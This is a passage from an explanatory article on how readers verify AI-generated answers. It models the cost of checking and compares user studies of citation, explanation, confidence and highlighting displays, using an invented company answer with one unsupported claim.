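Not checking an answer is often sensible. One student told Seymour and colleagues that they used AI mainly to get ideas and then turned to more reliable sources. An unsupported sentence does little harm in that case. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9% of people said important or high-stakes subjects led them to double-check. About 81% had come across inaccurate answers in the previous month, so most users know that chatbots make mistakes.

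*Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how much time a person should spend checking AI output. In a simple version, a claim is wrong with probability q, and an error that slips through does harm H. Each minute of checking costs c. After t minutes, the chance that the reader has still not found an existing error is e^(−λt), where a larger λ means that errors are easier to find. The reader wants to minimise the total expected cost:

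c·t + q·H·e^(−λt)

The cost is lowest when

q·e^(−λt) = c / (λH)

The left-hand side is the chance that the claim is wrong and the reader has missed the error. The right-hand side is a threshold that depends only on the effort of checking, the harm of an error and how easy errors are to find. If the chance that the claim is wrong is below this threshold before any checking, the reader does best not to check it. In this model, a better AI also does not reduce the share of errors missed by a well-informed reader who still checks, because that reader spends less time checking.

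Suppose a missed error is as bad as 200 minutes spent checking, and checking reduces the remaining risk of error at a rate of λ = 0.5 per minute. Further checking is then worthwhile only while the risk is above 1%. If 20% of claims are wrong and the reader knows it, they check for six minutes, which reduces the risk to 1%. A reader who believes that only 4% are wrong stops after less than three minutes, when the risk is still 5%. A reader who believes the rate is below 1% checks nothing, so the risk stays at 20%.

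How reasonable it is to skip a check therefore depends on how accurately the reader estimates the error rate. *Counting the Bandages* tests some of the model's predictions on AI reviewers, so it is not direct evidence about people. But the model explains how a small increase in trust could matter. If citations lower the reader's estimate without lowering the error rate, the reader will check less and miss more errors, even while correctly weighing the effort of checking against its benefits.

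Readers can correct their estimate only by checking claims, and only for the kinds of claims they check. Someone who regularly opens the citations for figures will learn roughly how often the system misreports figures. To learn how often it invents explanations like the one in S5, they would need to check explanations too. That takes longer, and few people are likely to do it for an answer that already looks well sourced.

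## Displays that help readers check an answer

To check the end of S5, a reader has to search three sources for export contracts that none of them mentions. A good display should shorten that search and leave the reader willing to accept supported claims. A display that cast doubt on everything would catch every error, but it wouldn't help the reader tell which claims are supported. The table shows what seven kinds of display would add to S5.

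| Display | What appears beside S5 | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| List of links | The address of the trade association's page | Open the page and read it |
| Passage | The sentence that gives 6% industry growth | Notice that it doesn't mention contracts |
| Whole document | The full page | Search it for contracts |
| Written explanation | A paragraph on why the claim follows | Compare the argument with the sources |
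| Confidence mark | "85% confident" | Guess which part is doubtful |
| Highlight | A colour on "thanks to new export contracts" | Decide whether the flag is right |
| Label for the kind of support | "Inferred" on the comparison, "unsupported" on the cause | Check the assumption behind the inference |

Researchers have tested most of these displays on readers, but usually with short answers that were either entirely right or entirely wrong. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about an answer like Harrow's, which has one unsupported claim among supported ones.

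### Passages, whole documents and written explanations

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people in the US to check details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were plausible errors that the researchers had asked a model to write. One group could search the whole article, a second saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third saw only a language model's explanation.

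| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The estimates in the last two rows follow from the two rows above them. Let h be the share of right answers that people accepted and w the share of wrong answers they accepted. Then:

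answers accepted = 0.7h + 0.3w

correct judgements = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.3(2w − 1), which gives w and then h.

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made different kinds of mistakes. People who saw explanations accepted nearly every right answer and more than half of the wrong ones. People who saw paragraphs caught the most wrong answers but rejected about one right answer in six.

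Irons and colleagues use earlier research on automation to explain why participants were poor at detecting errors. Software that finds information usually helps people, but software that also recommends a decision can make them complacent and leave them with too little knowledge of the context to notice a mistake. Participants in the explanation group could not open the article, so they had nothing to compare the explanation with.

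The way the researchers produced the explanations probably mattered too. They prompted the model to justify each answer but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. Some explanations mentioned the error anyway. The result therefore applies most strongly to one-sided explanations that readers mistake for an independent check. An explanation with arguments both for and against an answer might do less harm.

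The display affected accuracy more when an answer combined information from several places. One article reported that leaving food out for predators had cut nest attacks from 53% to 22%, but the false version gave a 35% rise in breeding success instead. On such lists and summaries, which Irons and colleagues call synthesised answers, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. On simple answers, such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate.

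The explanation group accepted synthesised answers most often and the paragraph group least often. Irons and colleagues suggest that people found it easier to accept an answer when checking was hard, and that they rejected answers the paragraphs could not fully confirm. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but such rejections could easily affect S5. A display that showed only the sentence with the industry's 6% would leave out Harrow's 20%, so a reader might reject a sound comparison.

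### Links, with and without an explanation

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 US adults eight difficult yes/no or either/or questions each. Each question came with an answer from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. Each answer included an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often people adopted the assistant's answer.

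| Assistant's answer | Neither | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Without any display, people adopted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to adopt both right and wrong answers. Links made them more likely to adopt right answers and less likely to adopt wrong ones.

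Links alone caught the most errors, but whether they gave the most correct final answers depends on how often the assistant is right. If that share is a, the share of questions that people get right is:

with links: 0.734a + 0.318(1 − a)

with both: 0.799a + 0.231(1 − a)

Links alone and links with an explanation lead to the same share of correct final answers when the assistant's accuracy, a, is about 0.57. With a more accurate assistant, adding an explanation would give more correct final answers, though people would catch fewer of the assistant's errors. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate assistant the same way. Links alone could still be better for medical or legal questions, where accepting a wrong answer may do far more harm than doubting a right one.

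Links helped only to a limited extent because participants clicked on them for only about a quarter of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 never clicked at all. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a link still adopted the assistant's answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% for those who did not. Kim and colleagues had chosen links to real, relevant pages, so the links in an ordinary product would probably help less.

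People also noticed some contradictions. In one explanation, the assistant claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million. People adopted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, so some of the difference may come from the particular questions they answered. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions.

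### Putting the evidence in the same window

People open evidence more readily when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to reveal two documents beside each verdict before choosing whether to use it or do more research. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

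That is far more than in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but the tasks were different. Warren and colleagues told participants to imagine they were about to publish an assessment, which gave them a reason to be careful. The display's convenience probably explains some of the difference, but not necessarily all of it.

Written explanations led people to use the evidence less in this experiment too. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% with one. But the explanations had no significant effect on which verdicts people used. People used 36% of the wrong verdicts without an explanation, 32% with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and 39% with an explanation of its verdict. For correct verdicts, the figures were 73%, 71% and 76%, respectively.

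An explanation may therefore do less harm when readers can also see the evidence than when it replaces the evidence, as it did in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different explanations and involved different decisions. All the groups in *Show me the evidence* could open the documents, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the evidence itself helped.

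In one study, researchers hid the names of the sources so that participants' opinions of those sources wouldn't affect the results. Some participants then judged the evidence by whether it contained statistics. A display should name the source beside each passage, or readers may take precise numbers as a sign of reliability.

A passage also has to be short enough to read and long enough to make sense. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes BLIP, a system that removes parts of a document as long as the model that answered the question still gives an equivalent answer. It stops when removing any remaining sentence would change the answer. On five sets of questions, this left about 3–11% of the text, and finding it cost slightly more than answering the question.

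Lin and colleagues tested the display on just eight people, who checked answers about a police report, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial document. Participants rated the usefulness of BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary search. They thought BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for the search passages. When given no passage, they typically ran about two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches. The study did not measure whether anyone caught more errors, so it is stronger evidence that people liked BLIP's passages than that the passages helped them.

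A minimal passage can leave out something the reader needs. For example, one passage from a use-of-force record named a "reporting officer" but did not make clear whether that officer had used force. A model may accept such a passage as sufficient when a person would not.

Lin and colleagues call these passages "verifiable provenance", but their test shows only that a passage is enough to reproduce the answer, not that the model used it the first time. For S4, a model that has memorized Harrow's founding year might answer 1974 whatever text it is given, and BLIP could then keep an irrelevant sentence.

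### Confidence marks and highlights

A confidence mark takes almost no time to read, but it is useful only if it is accurate. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren and colleagues showed each participant a screenshot of an answer about plant care, physics or medication. Depending on the group, the answer had a label for high or low confidence, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, icons with a confident or cautious sentence, or no mark.

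Among people who saw a confidence mark, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the mark changed people's ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. The mark had a similar effect on correct and incorrect answers, so a badly calibrated one would mislead readers as easily as a well-calibrated one would help them.

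Participants rated a picture instead of making a decision, so they had little reason to study the marks, and the experiment does not show whether the marks would change what people do.

In interviews, eight people aged 16 to 29 interpreted confidence differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer. If the Harrow answer were marked 85% confident, a reader might conclude that about one claim in six was wrong, but would not know which one.

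Highlighting can show readers where an answer may be wrong. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), participants preferred a design that coloured every phrase according to a factuality score. People who had rated an answer highly despite its errors trusted it less once they saw the scores. The researchers wrote both the answer and the scores by hand, so the results show what highlighting might achieve with a very good error detector.

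Imperfect highlighting can make people reject correct answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) separately tested highlights on uncertain text and a disclaimer about relying on the AI. Participants answered questions from a law school entrance test and made numerical estimates. Both displays made people less likely to adopt the AI's estimate outright, but according to Warren and colleagues, the highlights also made them more likely to reject correct answers. Results differed enough between the two tasks that the 2024 paper warns against assuming a display will work elsewhere.

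Highlighting can also link an answer to the facts behind it. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) gave matching colours to facts in a user's question and the parts of the answer that used them. The colours cut the average checking time from 62 to 47 seconds and helped people recognise correct answers, but they also made people more likely to believe wrong ones.

This is probably because matching colours show which facts an answer mentions but not whether its reasoning is sound. If the growth figure in S2 were 25%, the links to 480 million and 400 million would still look right, but showing the calculation would expose the mistake.

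### The Harrow answer in two displays

With ordinary footnotes, the reader would see something like this:

> Revenue was 480 million euros (source 1). That is 20% more than in 2024 (sources 1 and 2). The industry grew 6% (source 3). The firm was founded in 1974 (source 3). It is outgrowing its industry, thanks to new export contracts (source 3).

All five sentences look equally well sourced. Sarkar and colleagues proposed labels for different kinds of support and drew a mock-up that distinguishes quotations and paraphrases from various kinds of inference. A similar display for Harrow could split S5 in two and mark what came from memory or has no source.

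| Claim | Label | What the reader can open |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue was 480 million euros. | Quoted | The sentence in the annual report |
| That is 20% more than in 2024. | Calculated | (480 − 400) / 400 = 0.20, with the report's sentence and the table cell with its headers |
| The industry grew 6%. | Quoted | The sentence on the trade association's page |
| The firm was founded in 1974. | From memory | A note that source 3 also gives 1974, with the sentence |
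| It is outgrowing its industry. | Inferred | The figures 20% and 6%, and the assumption that both measure revenue growth over the same year |
| New export contracts are the reason. | Unsupported | A note that none of the three sources mentions the contracts |

A reader with only a minute could now go straight to the last two rows. But these labels are all correct because the example is invented. A real system would have to work out the labels, and it could do so much more accurately for some than for others.

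### Which labels a system could get right

"Quoted" is the easiest label to assign, since software can search the sources for the same words or figures. The software should also show the surrounding text, because a matching figure may belong to another year or division. But a match doesn't establish where the model got the claim, so software that looks for matches would label S4 "quoted" too.

The label "Calculated" can be just as reliable if the system uses a calculator and records the call, as in *TRACER*. Software can then repeat the calculation and find its inputs in the sources. If the model did the arithmetic as it wrote, the system would first have to reconstruct the formula, which is easy for S2 but harder for a figure with many inputs. In either case, software may not detect that the two revenue figures cover different divisions.

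The label "inferred" takes more judgement to apply. An LLM judge could suggest it, find the relevant passages and state the assumption. But models handled inference badly in *GenProve*, and people disagree even about simpler labels for support. The label would therefore work better as a signal that readers should check the reasoning than as a judgement of whether it is sound.

No current system could reliably label S4 "from memory", because the page and the model's memory agree on the year. If none of the sources gave the year, the system could report that, but this wouldn't show whether the year came from the model's memory or was made up.

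Detectors often flag claims that the sources do support, so the label "unsupported" may be wrong. "No support found in these sources" would be more accurate, because the checker may have missed the evidence.

A developer could therefore build a more modest version now, with labels for an exact match, a recorded calculation, support found by a judge, and no support found. S4 would be labeled "matches source 3", which is true and helps the reader check the year, as long as the display doesn't suggest that the model took the year from that page.

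### False alarms, clutter and unmarked text

The wording and appearance of a mark can limit the damage from false alarms. A small note that the system found no support prompts readers to check the claim, while red text might suggest that the claim is false.

Six labels are manageable in a five-sentence answer, but a long research report could need hundreds. Some people who tried BLIP found long passages hard to interpret, and asked for important words to be highlighted and for a way to expand or shorten the passage. Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted excerpts tied to particular claims, and tended to prefer menus that opened within the answer over pop-up windows. But extra material helps only if people use it. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of explanations for RAG answers, some participants dismissed or overlooked the explanations because they felt they already knew the topic.

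Marking only the doubtful claims would reduce clutter, but it can cause the implied truth effect, in which unmarked claims look verified. In the earlier example of a detector that checked 1,000 sentences, 20 of the 740 unflagged sentences (2.7%) were unsupported, compared with 10% of all the sentences. Readers therefore have reason to worry less about unflagged sentences, but not to treat them as verified.

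If every claim is marked, readers don't have to guess what a missing mark means, but the detector will label any unsupported claim it misses as supported. If it wrongly labelled the claim about export contracts "support found", S5 might mislead more readers than it would with an ordinary footnote. Showing the supposed evidence beside the label would reduce this risk, because readers could see that the passage doesn't mention contracts.

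Researchers could compare these designs by giving readers answers that are mostly supported but contain one unsupported claim, which the detector sometimes misses. They would need to count both the unsupported claims readers accept and the supported claims they reject. A display that helped readers only when the detector was right would be risky to deploy.
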